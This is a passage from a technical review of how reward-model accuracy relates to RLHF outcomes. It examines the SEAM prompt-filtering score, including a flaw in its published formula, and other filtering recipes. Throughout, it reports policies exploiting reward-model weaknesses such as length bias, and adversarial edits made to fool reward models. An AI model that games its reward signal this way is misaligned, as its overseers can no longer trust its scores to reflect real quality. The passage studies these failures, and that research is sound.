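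### Different policies, different best reward models

A reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. In the theoretical example, two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the response favored by the first model learns almost nothing from that model, but it may learn quickly from the second.

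The researchers checked this by using RLOO again to train their six Pythia and Llama policies with the four public reward models whose accuracy they had measured. The table gives the average gain in ArmoRM's score, with the reward models ordered by accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. "SFT" marks policies the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" marks versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

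| Policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

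RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the most accurate on those pairs but produced the largest gain for only one of the six policies. High variance wasn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most during training, but little of that increase was real improvement because its accuracy was low.

On-policy accuracy was a better guide here. For four policies, the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy, or tied for it, also produced the largest gain. For Pythia-1B, its gain was within the margin of error of the largest. Choosing by on-policy accuracy would have given a much smaller gain only for Pythia-2.8B, 0.131 instead of 0.167. So accuracy is a poor guide mainly when it is measured on responses the policy didn't generate, at least for reward models that nobody has altered to have unusually small gaps.

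### From benchmarks to trained policies

Researchers noticed the weak link between reward model accuracy and policy performance before they had a theory to explain it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and compared the others' accuracy with how well the resulting policies performed. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still differ considerably in performance.

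Wen and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's responses with ones from the policy they were training. This raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-$n$, to 0.64, so on-policy test pairs do not always help. Using more responses per prompt helped more reliably.

A second study from 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues), used human judges. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine leading reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, were negatively correlated with the votes. Accuracy on a large and varied set of human preferences predicted the votes best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Some of the nine policies did no better than the original model, including one trained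 with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

Reward variance can't explain those failures. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. They used the reward models only to rank responses when making the pairs, so the size of the score gaps had no effect. The failures must have come from which responses the reward models ranked highly.

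Best-of-$n$ sampling also depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ results so well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on new prompts, mostly by checking whether they scored the one correct response above three incorrect ones. They then used each model to choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87.

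The same benchmark was much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 17 reward models. The benchmark helped identify the worst reward models, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on it produced similarly good policies. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and these policies came close to the 60.3 averaged by a version trained with DPO on the same preference data.

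Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO, and these had all started from a different model than the policy had. Even a small difference could matter. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a poor match for a policy based on Tulu 3 8B SFT, although both models are built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, rather than using the published reward model directly.

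It is unclear why shared lineage helps. A reward model that starts from the policy's own checkpoint may represent the policy's responses more accurately, but the experiment didn't measure on-policy accuracy or reward variance. The results for the six Pythia and Llama policies are consistent with a benefit from shared lineage but don't confirm it. The best reward model for every Llama policy was built on Llama, but those reward models were also the most accurate on the policies' responses.

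### Newer attempts at prediction

Research from 2026 has improved the predictions somewhat. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that an update depends on a response's probability as well as its advantage. Suppose an excellent response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The first update then pushes the mediocre response up about 26 times as hard as the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this and can speed up training.

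Other errors make little difference. Training makes a bad response less likely if it scores below the policy's average, even if the reward model ranks it above a better response. The researchers therefore proposed a "harm-aware" accuracy that ignores misrankings when all the rejected responses score below that average. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

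*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, although the reward rose in both runs. The researchers found that RRM-32B more often chose the right response for a bad reason, such as its formatting. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can learn to exploit such a reason, so this is a systematic error that accuracy doesn't detect. However, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which could also have contributed to the difference.

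*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, gives even weaker predictions. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, but the comparison used only six reward models, so a correlation would have to be more than twice as large to be statistically significant.

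All these correlations depend on how much the reward models in a study vary in quality. Wen and colleagues deliberately made some of theirs bad, which makes accuracy look more useful. Frick and colleagues chose nine that were already among the best, so there were only small differences to predict. Accuracy is useful for rejecting poor reward models, but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

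### Other explanations for saturation

Given these findings, mismatch between the reward model and human judges is only one of several possible explanations for the saturation in the Stack Exchange experiment, where better policies and reward models eventually stopped improving the result.

Low reward variance is another possible explanation. Better policies may write answers of more similar quality, so the reward model gives them more similar scores. The Llama results fit this explanation. Reward variance was between 0.25 and 0.34 for the Instruct policies and between 0.40 and 0.64 for the SFT policies, and the Instruct policies' gains were less than half as large. But the Instruct policies had already received more training, so they may also have had less room to improve.

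Saturation could also be due to limits in the training or the test. Every run lasted 200 PPO steps, which may have been too few for differences between good reward models to appear. GPT-4's ten-point grades may miss small improvements. Malik and colleagues observed a levelling off near the DPO result, which suggests a limit shared by many reward models, perhaps from the policy or the preference data. Differences in lineage can't explain the Stack Exchange result, because every policy and reward model came from LLaMA2-7B.

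The improvement after removing mismatched questions seems to support mismatch as the explanation, but doesn't prove it. Reward models make more mistakes when responses are close in quality, and the scores they give such responses are often close too. Removing mismatched questions may therefore also remove many questions with low reward variance.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the order and the spread of the scores independently. Researchers would start with a policy and a reward model that had reached the plateau, sample several responses to each prompt and rank them with a gold reward model. In one run, they would reassign the reward model's scores to follow the gold model's ranking, with the highest score going to the best response, which would remove every misranking without changing the spread. In another run, they would keep the original order and stretch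 the scores to the same spread on every prompt. The experiment would need an algorithm that doesn't rescale scores within a group, such as RLOO.

| Change to training | If mismatch causes the plateau | If low variance causes it | If the policy or the test has reached its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, correct order | Clear improvement | Little change | Little change |
| Same order, equal spread | Little change, or worse | Clear improvement | Little change |
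| Many more steps | Little change, or worse | Slow improvement | Little change |

The last row requires a weak KL penalty, because under a strong one, small score gaps would have little effect however long training lasted. The plateau could also have more than one cause. In that case, a run with both the correct order and an equal spread would do better than a run with only one of those changes.

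## SEAM: a score for prompts the reward model is likely to misjudge

In the Stack Exchange experiment, removing the questions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed improved the final model. But experts had to compare two answers to each question to find those disagreements, which would take too long for a full training set. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed SEAM, an automatic score for choosing which prompts to remove. Training on data filtered with SEAM also gave a better model, although their published formula conflicts with their definition.

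### Filtering by hand

The researchers tested the hand filter with their best policy and best reward model. They removed the questions that had produced a mismatch, ran PPO on the rest and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the questions. GPT-4 gave higher grades to the model trained on the filtered questions, and the difference was statistically significant over three random seeds (p < 0.05).

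The researchers don't give the size of the full training set, so it is hard to know how much of it the filter removed. The filter can have removed only about 400 questions, because annotators had judged only 1,000. If the full set contained 20,000 questions, an unfiltered training run of 6,400 would have included only about 130 of those 400, which seems too few to matter much. If the researchers trained only on the 1,000 annotated questions, the filter removed 40% of the data.

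A single pair of answers is also weak evidence of how often the reward model misjudges answers to a question. If it misjudged 40% of pairs on every question, removing the questions with observed mismatches would be like removing questions at random. The filter can help only if the reward model misjudges pairs more often on some questions than on others. Suppose it misjudges 20% of pairs on half the questions and 60% on the other half. Removing every question whose one pair it misjudged would lower the average mismatch rate on the remaining questions from 40% to 33%, so even a filter based on expert judgements would leave most of the errors. The researchers compared SEAM with removing the same number of questions at random, but they don't report this comparison for the hand filter.

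### From seamlessness to SEAM

*Seamlessness* is Lu and colleagues' term for how well a reward model and a policy fit together on a prompt. A misjudged response affects training only if the policy writes it, so their definition multiplies the size of each misjudgement by the probability of the response:

$$S(x) = \int \pi_0(y \mid x)\, m(x, y)\, dP_h(y).$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $m(x, y)$ is how badly the reward model misjudges that response. The integral averages over $P_h$, a distribution over responses that the reward model misjudges. Despite the name, seamlessness by this definition is higher when the fit is worse.

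In the Python example, the toy policy writes the faulty function half the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the correct one. The product for this response is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the policy wrote the faulty function only once in a million attempts, the product would be 0.000001, and the same misjudgement would hardly matter.

Nobody can list every response that a reward model misjudges. SEAM therefore replaces the integral with a sum over a small set $\mathcal{X}$ of test responses:

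$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, m(x, y).$$

The sum still needs a value for each misjudgement. In the hand filter, this came from the annotators. SEAM instead compares each test response with a *reference answer* $y^+$, a good answer that the dataset already contains:

$$m(x, y) = \max\big\{r_\theta(x, y) - r_\theta(x, y^+),\; 0\big\}.$$

The test responses should all be worse than the reference answer, so a reliable reward model would score them lower. If the reference answer scores 1.0 and a test response scores 1.5, the misjudgement is 0.5. If the test response scores 0.2, the reward model has ranked the two correctly, so the misjudgement is 0.

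This calculation requires a reference answer for every prompt. Stack Exchange questions come with answers, but many reinforcement learning datasets contain only prompts, as InstructGPT's did. Developers would have to write or generate reference answers before using SEAM on such data.

The method is also sensitive to errors in the reward model's score for the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is correct but very short, and the reward model scores it 0 because it favours long answers. If the test responses all score between 0.5 and 2, every one counts as a misjudgement, even if the reward model ranks them correctly among themselves. The reward model could still train the policy well on that prompt if the policy never writes anything like the reference answer.

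### Three ways to build the test responses

SEAM has three versions, which differ only in where the test responses come from. Each uses 30 responses per prompt. The last column of the table gives the average log-likelihood that Lu and colleagues measured under their best policy. They take the logarithm of a response's probability and divide it by the response's length, so values closer to zero mark responses that the policy is more likely to generate.

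| Version | Test responses | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SEAM-GPT | Worse answers written by GPT-4 | −1.81 |
| SEAM-Contrast | Answers to similar questions | −3.07 |
| SEAM-Adv | Answers edited to fool the reward model | −9.17 to −9.87 |

For SEAM-GPT, the researchers gave GPT-4 a question with its correct answer and asked for 30 different answers of lower quality. Each had to be one paragraph long and contain at least one flaw, such as a factual mistake, a misunderstanding of the question, irrelevant information or bad grammar. Stack Exchange answers are often longer than a paragraph, so a reward model that favours longer answers may score the reference answer higher just because of its length. SEAM-GPT could then miss the length bias that a policy would learn to exploit.

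Shen, Chen and colleagues devised SEAM-Contrast, which takes the test responses for each question from the answers to 30 similar but distinct questions. They found these among more than a million questions using a sentence-embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that their similarity can be measured. In their example, one question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other asks about additive ones. "Red, green and blue" answers the second question well but is wrong for the first.

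Lu and colleagues go too far in saying that a question's own answer is guaranteed to be better than the retrieved one. When Shen, Chen and colleagues checked similar pairs from Stack Exchange by hand, a majority of three annotators picked the question's own answer in 81% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the retrieved answer may have been just as useful. The StackLLaMA reward model did no better than chance on these pairs. For a similar reward model, about half of the 30 test responses would therefore count as misjudgements, and SEAM-Contrast may then have trouble telling an unusually difficult question from an ordinary one.

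SEAM-Adv starts with a poor answer and uses automatic attacks, most of which replace individual words, to change it until the reward model scores it higher than the good answer, so every successful edit produces a misjudgement. But the edits often make the text incoherent, and the policy would almost never write it. The edited answers have average log-likelihoods only slightly above −10.4, the value any response would get from a policy that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary.

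None of the three versions samples its test responses from the policy. SEAM weights each response by its probability under the policy to compensate, but 30 responses can't represent everything a policy might write. A 100-token response with an average log-likelihood of −1.81 per token has a probability of about $10^{-79}$. The test responses are useful only if the policy makes similar mistakes. If GPT-4's bad answers to the Python question all contain syntax errors, they won't show that the reward model overrates working code that doesn't remove duplicates.

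Sampling from the policy would solve this problem, but people would then have to judge which responses were worse. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, have people judge a small share of the data. They sample responses from the policy, put the reward scores and log-likelihoods for each prompt on a common scale, and select the responses with the largest gap between the two for judging. Their conflict score requires no reference answer.

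### The length correction and the sign problem

Longer responses have lower probabilities, so the original sum would depend mostly on the shortest test responses. The reward model could badly misjudge all the long responses without visibly changing the score.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the response, $|y|$. They then remark that the logarithm makes SEAM negative. Read literally, this replaces the probability in the sum with the average log-likelihood:

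$$\text{SEAM}_{\log}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} m(x, y)\, \frac{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Under the original definition, a high score means that the policy is likely to write responses the reward model misjudges, so developers should remove the prompts with the highest scores. The researchers instead remove those with the lowest. The score multiplies the size of the misjudgement by the logarithm of the response's likelihood. Because that logarithm is negative, a larger misjudgement lowers the score, so removing the lowest scores tends to remove the prompts with large misjudgements, as intended. But a less likely response has a more negative logarithm, which also lowers the score, so the method tends to remove prompts whose misjudged responses are unlikely rather than likely.

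For example, two prompts might each have one misjudged test response, with an error of 0.5. The response to prompt A is plausible under the policy, with an average log-likelihood of −1.81 per token, while the response to prompt B has an average of −9.87. To compare the two forms of the score while still correcting for length, the table converts each average back into a typical probability per token.

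| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the misjudgement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.81 | −9.87 |
| Typical probability per token | 16% | 0.005% |
| Misjudgement × typical probability | 0.082 | 0.000026 |
| Misjudgement × average log-likelihood | −0.9 | −4.9 |

With probabilities, prompt A's score is about 3,000 times as high as prompt B's, so filtering removes A first. With log-likelihoods, B has the lower score, so filtering removes B first, even though the policy almost never writes B's bad response. Filtering by log-likelihoods would remove A first only if the reward model's error on A exceeded 2.7 points, more than five times its error on B.

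Other readings of the formula don't fit the paper either. Taking the logarithm of the whole sum would also produce negative values, but it would keep the original order, so the safest prompts would have the lowest scores. Removing those prompts would leave the worst ones in the data. Multiplying the misjudgement by the typical probability and negating the product would give negative scores in the right order, but the researchers don't mention a minus sign.

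The paper doesn't resolve the contradiction, and neither does the description in Lu and colleagues' public code repository, which only repeats the abstract. The published results used whichever version of the formula was in the code that calculated the scores.

The practical effect may be smaller than the example suggests. The researchers ranked the prompts separately for each version of SEAM, so they didn't compare GPT-4's plausible answers with incoherent adversarial ones. If average log-likelihoods within SEAM-GPT ranged from −1.4 to −2.2, the log form would give the least likely responses 1.6 times as much weight as the most likely ones, when it should give them less than half as much. But if the misjudgements ranged from 0 to 3 points, their size would still determine most of the ranking.

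The log form may therefore work mainly as a filter for large reward errors, with a weaker tendency to remove prompts with test responses to which the policy assigns low likelihood. One could test this by ranking the prompts by the sum of the misjudgements alone, without the likelihood. If this worked as well, there would be no evidence that the likelihood contributes anything. The researchers don't report such a test.

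### Training on the filtered data

To test SEAM as a filter, Lu and colleagues reused the policies and reward models from their earlier experiment. They removed the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores, repeated PPO, and had GPT-4 grade the results as before. They report results for the five best policies and the five best reward models, where performance had levelled off.

Filtering with any of the three versions gave better results than training on the full dataset. SEAM-GPT did best, followed by SEAM-Contrast and SEAM-Adv. Removing a random 20% of the prompts made no statistically significant difference, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer prompts. Every run had the same length, so filtering changed the mix of prompts without reducing the number of updates.

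The researchers also compared SEAM with a filter that used no reward model. It removed the data with the highest *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case LLaMA2-7B. This baseline is especially relevant if they used the log form of SEAM, which also tends to remove prompts associated with unlikely text. But they don't discuss in their written results how much better SEAM did than the perplexity filter.

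The abstract reports a 4.5% gain from filtering but doesn't specify which version of SEAM or which pair of models it refers to. If the gain is relative and the model trained on the full data averaged 5.5 out of ten, the filtered model averaged about 5.75. An average over 1,000 questions can detect this difference, since the 95% margin of error would be about 0.18 points if grades were independent and had a standard deviation of 2 points. Repeated training runs can differ by more than this margin allows for, so a reliable estimate would also need several runs with filtering and several without.

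With SEAM-GPT, better policies and reward models again led to somewhat better final models. This is stronger evidence that misjudged responses had contributed to the plateau than the hand filter provided, because the hand filter may also have removed many prompts with low reward variance. SEAM depends on the size of the error, so a near-tie adds little to the score. That makes low variance a less likely explanation for the gain, although the researchers didn't measure the variance of the prompts they removed.

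Filtering by SEAM may also remove prompts that are bad for other reasons. If a prompt is unclear or its reference answer is wrong, GPT-4 may write a "worse" answer that is actually better, and the reward model would be right to score it higher. Training without that prompt could still help. The researchers didn't have people check whether low-scoring prompts produced more mismatches on the policy's own responses, though they could have done so with the 1,000 prompts the annotators had already judged.

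### Why SEAM-GPT did best

Lu and colleagues attribute the ranking of the three versions to how natural their test responses are. The policy is most likely to write responses like GPT-4's bad answers and least likely to write adversarial ones, so the reward model's errors on GPT-4's answers should matter more for training. The likelihoods they measured follow the same order as the results.

GPT-4's answers contain deliberate mistakes, so most of them were probably worse than the reference answers, while some of the retrieved answers may not have been. For SEAM-Adv, the reward model may make large misjudgements on almost every prompt, because the attacks search for them. The score could then reflect how easily the attack succeeded on a particular text, rather than how well the reward model judges ordinary answers to that prompt.

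SEAM-GPT has a further advantage in this experiment because GPT-4 also graded the final models. The filter removes questions on which the reward model gives higher scores to answers that GPT-4 wrote to be bad. On the remaining questions, the reward model's scores agree better with GPT-4's judgments of quality, so a policy trained on them could get higher grades from GPT-4 without writing responses that people like more. This can't fully explain the improvement, since SEAM-Contrast also raised the grades without using GPT-4 to build its test responses. But it may have widened the gap between the two methods, and human grades would show by how much.

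### How many prompts to remove, and which ones

The researchers also tested removing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the prompts, using their best policy and best reward model. Performance rose until about 40% were removed, then gradually declined, which they describe as a trade-off between the quality and amount of data. Yet they set the rate at 20% "based on this observation" and don't explain why they chose half the best rate. Nothing in the results sets 20% apart, though a developer might prefer to remove fewer prompts to keep a wider range of questions.

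The peak is close to the 40% mismatch rate between the reward model and the annotators, but there is no reason to think the two numbers have the same cause. The mismatch rate is measured over pairs of answers, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the prompts are bad. The peak comes from a single pair of models and could be different for another dataset or a longer run.

If SEAM measured only how well a particular policy and reward model fit together, the low-scoring prompts should differ between pairs of models. Lu and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring 20% of prompts for three pairs, matching the best, third-best and fifth-best policies with the reward models of the same rank.

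| Pairs compared | Share of removed prompts in common |
|---|---|
| Best and third-best | 72% |
| Third-best and fifth-best | 69% |
| Best and fifth-best | 64% |

Two random selections of 20% would share only 20% of their prompts, so most of what SEAM detects doesn't depend on the particular pair. Some questions may be hard for any reward model of this kind, or may have poor reference answers. The models were also similar, since they all started from LLaMA2-7B and were trained on data from the same site. If every pair used the same test responses, that would have increased the overlap further.

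The overlap is convenient for developers who train several versions of a model, because they could calculate the scores once and reuse most of the selection. But it weakens the case for a measure that involves both the policy and the reward model. The overlap falls as the pairs become less alike, so the choice of models has some effect. However, the researchers changed the two together, so we can't tell from their results which one caused it.

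### Adding training data for low-scoring prompts

Removing a prompt keeps the reward model's errors on it out of training, but it also prevents the policy from learning from that prompt. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the low-scoring prompts and tried to improve both models on them.

They again selected the lowest-scoring 20%. For each of these prompts and its reference answer, they used the similar-question strategy to create five additional examples for the policy's supervised fine-tuning and five additional preference pairs for the reward model. They then trained both models on the larger datasets and ran PPO. For comparison, they did the same with a random 20% of the prompts and with all of them, and also trained a model without extra data.

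Choosing prompts with SEAM worked better than choosing them at random and about as well as using all of them. For a set of 10,000 prompts, selecting with SEAM would add 10,000 examples for each model instead of 50,000. The abstract reports a 4% improvement over "standard augmentation methods", presumably meaning random selection, since the paper describes SEAM's results as comparable to those from using all prompts.

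The random baseline makes this evidence fairly strong. All the augmented models received the same kind of extra data, including reference answers to questions they would later see in reinforcement learning, so access to such data can't explain SEAM's advantage over random selection. But because the researchers trained both models on the extra data, it isn't clear whether the gain came from a reward model that made fewer mistakes or a policy that started with better answers. Training only one of the models on the extra data would separate the two effects.

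The sign problem may do less harm here than in filtering. If the log form selects prompts whose test responses have low probability under the policy, some of those prompts probably involve topics or styles that were rare in its training data, and extra examples could be especially useful for them. Filtering would discard these prompts, even though the policy might have benefited from training on them.

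The extra preference pairs contain answers to similar questions, so they may teach the reward model to detect off-topic answers without improving its judgement of the policy's own answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead collects the policy's responses from before and after an update, treats the newer response as the better one, and trains the reward model on the resulting pairs. This requires no human labels, but the assumption fails if the update taught the policy to exploit the reward model, in which case training on the pairs would reinforce the reward model's mistake.

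### Limits and later use

All the SEAM experiments used questions from Stack Exchange and models from the LLaMA2 family, with GPT-4 as the judge. Stack Exchange suits the method unusually well because it has millions of questions with reference answers, and many similar questions for each one. A creative writing task, by contrast, may have no single answer that is better than all the others. The results also don't show whether SEAM would help newer reward models, which are more accurate on ordinary test pairs.

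SEAM can only rank prompts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no particular value separates good prompts from bad ones, so a developer has to choose how many to remove. The size of the misjudgements depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a SEAM score of −3 for one reward model may be equivalent to −30 for another. Developers would have to find the right share of prompts to remove by training several models at different filtering rates, as the researchers did.

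Calculating SEAM can take a lot of computation. With 30 test responses for each of 6,400 prompts, the reward model has to score 192,000 test responses and 6,400 reference answers. That total of 198,400 scores compares with 6,400 in one of the researchers' PPO runs, if each prompt gets one response. The policy also has to calculate the likelihood of every test response. SEAM-GPT requires GPT-4 to write all the test responses, though developers can reuse them with other models.

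The scores can also become outdated as the policy changes, because SEAM uses the starting policy's probabilities. The researchers tested SEAM only with fixed prompts and a fixed reward model. For systems that keep learning from new feedback, they suggest, but didn't test, dividing training into cycles and recalculating the scores at the start of each.

No replication of the SEAM results appears to have been published, and the method doesn't seem to have become a standard baseline. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), in a short review of data filtering for RLHF, lists methods that select preference pairs by the gap between their rewards or by reward and response length, but omits SEAM. *Rufus-Air* took a simpler approach and left out whole collections of prompts that its reward model couldn't score reliably.

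## Removing prompts the reward model cannot score reliably

SEAM needs a reference answer and 30 test responses for every prompt. Three training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use simpler rules based on the reward scores, the reward model's training data or the source of the prompts. All three use *prompt filtering*, which removes whole prompts from the reinforcement learning data.

Prompt filtering assumes that the reward model misjudges responses to some prompts much more often than responses to others. Even when this is true, filtering also removes pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If the mismatch rate is 20% on half the prompts and 60% on the other half, removing the worse half discards a third of all correctly ranked pairs.

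Filtering also assumes that developers can spot these prompts before training. A reward model that overrates long answers may do little harm on a prompt while the policy answers it in two sentences, but a lot once the policy has learned to write two pages. A filter applied at the start would keep that prompt.

### Pre-PPO: keeping prompts with low scores

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two ByteDance language models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They had a million prompts and collected five million more, mainly for maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing. Adding all the new prompts didn't help the smaller model, which averaged 37.7 on their test set with or without them.

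To find out why, the researchers looked at the reward scores. Their main reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, a Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several responses from the starting policy as the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the main reward model rated them better than the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and exploited weaknesses in the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

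Their method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the prompts with the lowest scores. It first normalises the scores within each domain, because typical scores differ between, say, maths and creative writing. The researchers kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, and added them to the original million.

On a harder test set, Pre-PPO raised the larger model's average from 34.0 to 35.1. The average reached 35.4 when the researchers also concentrated on coding and maths early in training. Human graders gave the model trained with both changes 67.6, against 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01). The researchers selected the prompts using only the smaller model, but the selection also helped a model six times as large. This supports the assumption that unreliability is at least partly a property of the prompt.

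A low score can also mean that a prompt is difficult, and a high score may be deserved. The researchers describe low-scoring prompts as both harder to learn from and harder to exploit, and their experiments don't separate these two effects. Some of the gain may have come from training on harder prompts rather than from more reliable scores.

Ranking prompts by score is riskier with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, because its training allows it to add a different constant to the scores on each prompt. Pre-PPO reduces this problem by comparing each response with a reference, so a score of 0.5 is meant to have the same meaning on every prompt. Still, a prompt's average score carries some information about the quality of its responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. When they first subtracted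 each prompt's average score, estimated from other responses, the selected responses' human helpfulness ratings were 0.07 to 0.33 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. The experiment didn't test whether a prompt's average score also predicts how often the reward model misranks its responses.

### Nemotron-Cascade: keeping familiar prompts

A developer can also try to avoid prompt shift by taking RLHF prompts from the reward model's training dataset. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which describes how NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement learning stages, starting with RLHF. Their reward model was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. They report that prompts unlike those in the dataset often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or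 misleading. They don't say how many runs failed.

They also left out maths and competitive programming, even where the preference data included them, because programs can check those answers more reliably in later stages. In an early experiment, keeping the maths prompts lowered performance on AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American maths competition, by 2%. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a drop of two percentage points equals 0.6 of a problem. *Rufus-Air* treats changes of up to 2.8 points on AIME as not meaningful for this reason. Wang and colleagues' main results average 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling error, but two training runs can still differ by chance. Without repeated runs, the 2% drop is weak evidence that the maths prompts did harm.

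Some scores were unreliable even on familiar prompts. After RLHF, the models did worse on IFEval, which tests whether they follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researchers attribute this partly to a reward model that favoured qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with the instructions. A later stage with automatic checks raised the 8B model's score above its level before RLHF.

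### Larger reward models and unfamiliar responses

Choosing familiar prompts doesn't prevent response shift, since the policy can still write unfamiliar answers to them. Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models handled such answers better. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest.

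The largest reward model gave the best style-adjusted results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25 than the smallest. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses, and training stayed stable for only 350 steps. The researchers extended this to 950 steps by bounding the rewards and changing how they averaged the loss. They didn't need these measures with the 72B model, although they tested this on a different policy.

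This is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar responses, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy on them and the larger reward models were also better on ordinary test pairs. Other results point the same way, including Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models delay overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared much smaller reward models and found that those with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million.

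However, a larger reward model isn't more robust to every kind of unfamiliar text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models got larger, and the 3B model was generally the hardest to fool. A larger reward model may handle a policy's ordinary drift better and still have loopholes that a deliberate search can find.

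### Rufus-Air: choosing a source the reward model can score

*Rufus-Air* describes how Amazon researchers trained a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. RLHF was the last of eight training stages and used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose among whole collections of prompts instead of scoring prompts individually. The table shows the three preference datasets they considered.

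| Dataset | Pairs left after removing faulty examples | Average length of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | 79 tokens |

The researchers chose HH-RLHF, a collection of short conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. They rejected HelpSteer3 because training on its prompts raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also excluded prompts with complex instructions and prompts for agents that use tools, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the requirements. Training on HH-RLHF caused problems at first too, most visibly in coding and instruction following, so they removed the 32% of examples with missing, empty or otherwise faulty responses.

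During the RLHF stage, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and its win rate on creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. These gains compare the model before and after RLHF, so they show that the stage worked, but not that HH-RLHF was the best source. The paper describes the results with the rejected sources but gives no numbers for them. It also doesn't explain why the Arena prompts weren't chosen.

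### Three rules applied to five prompts

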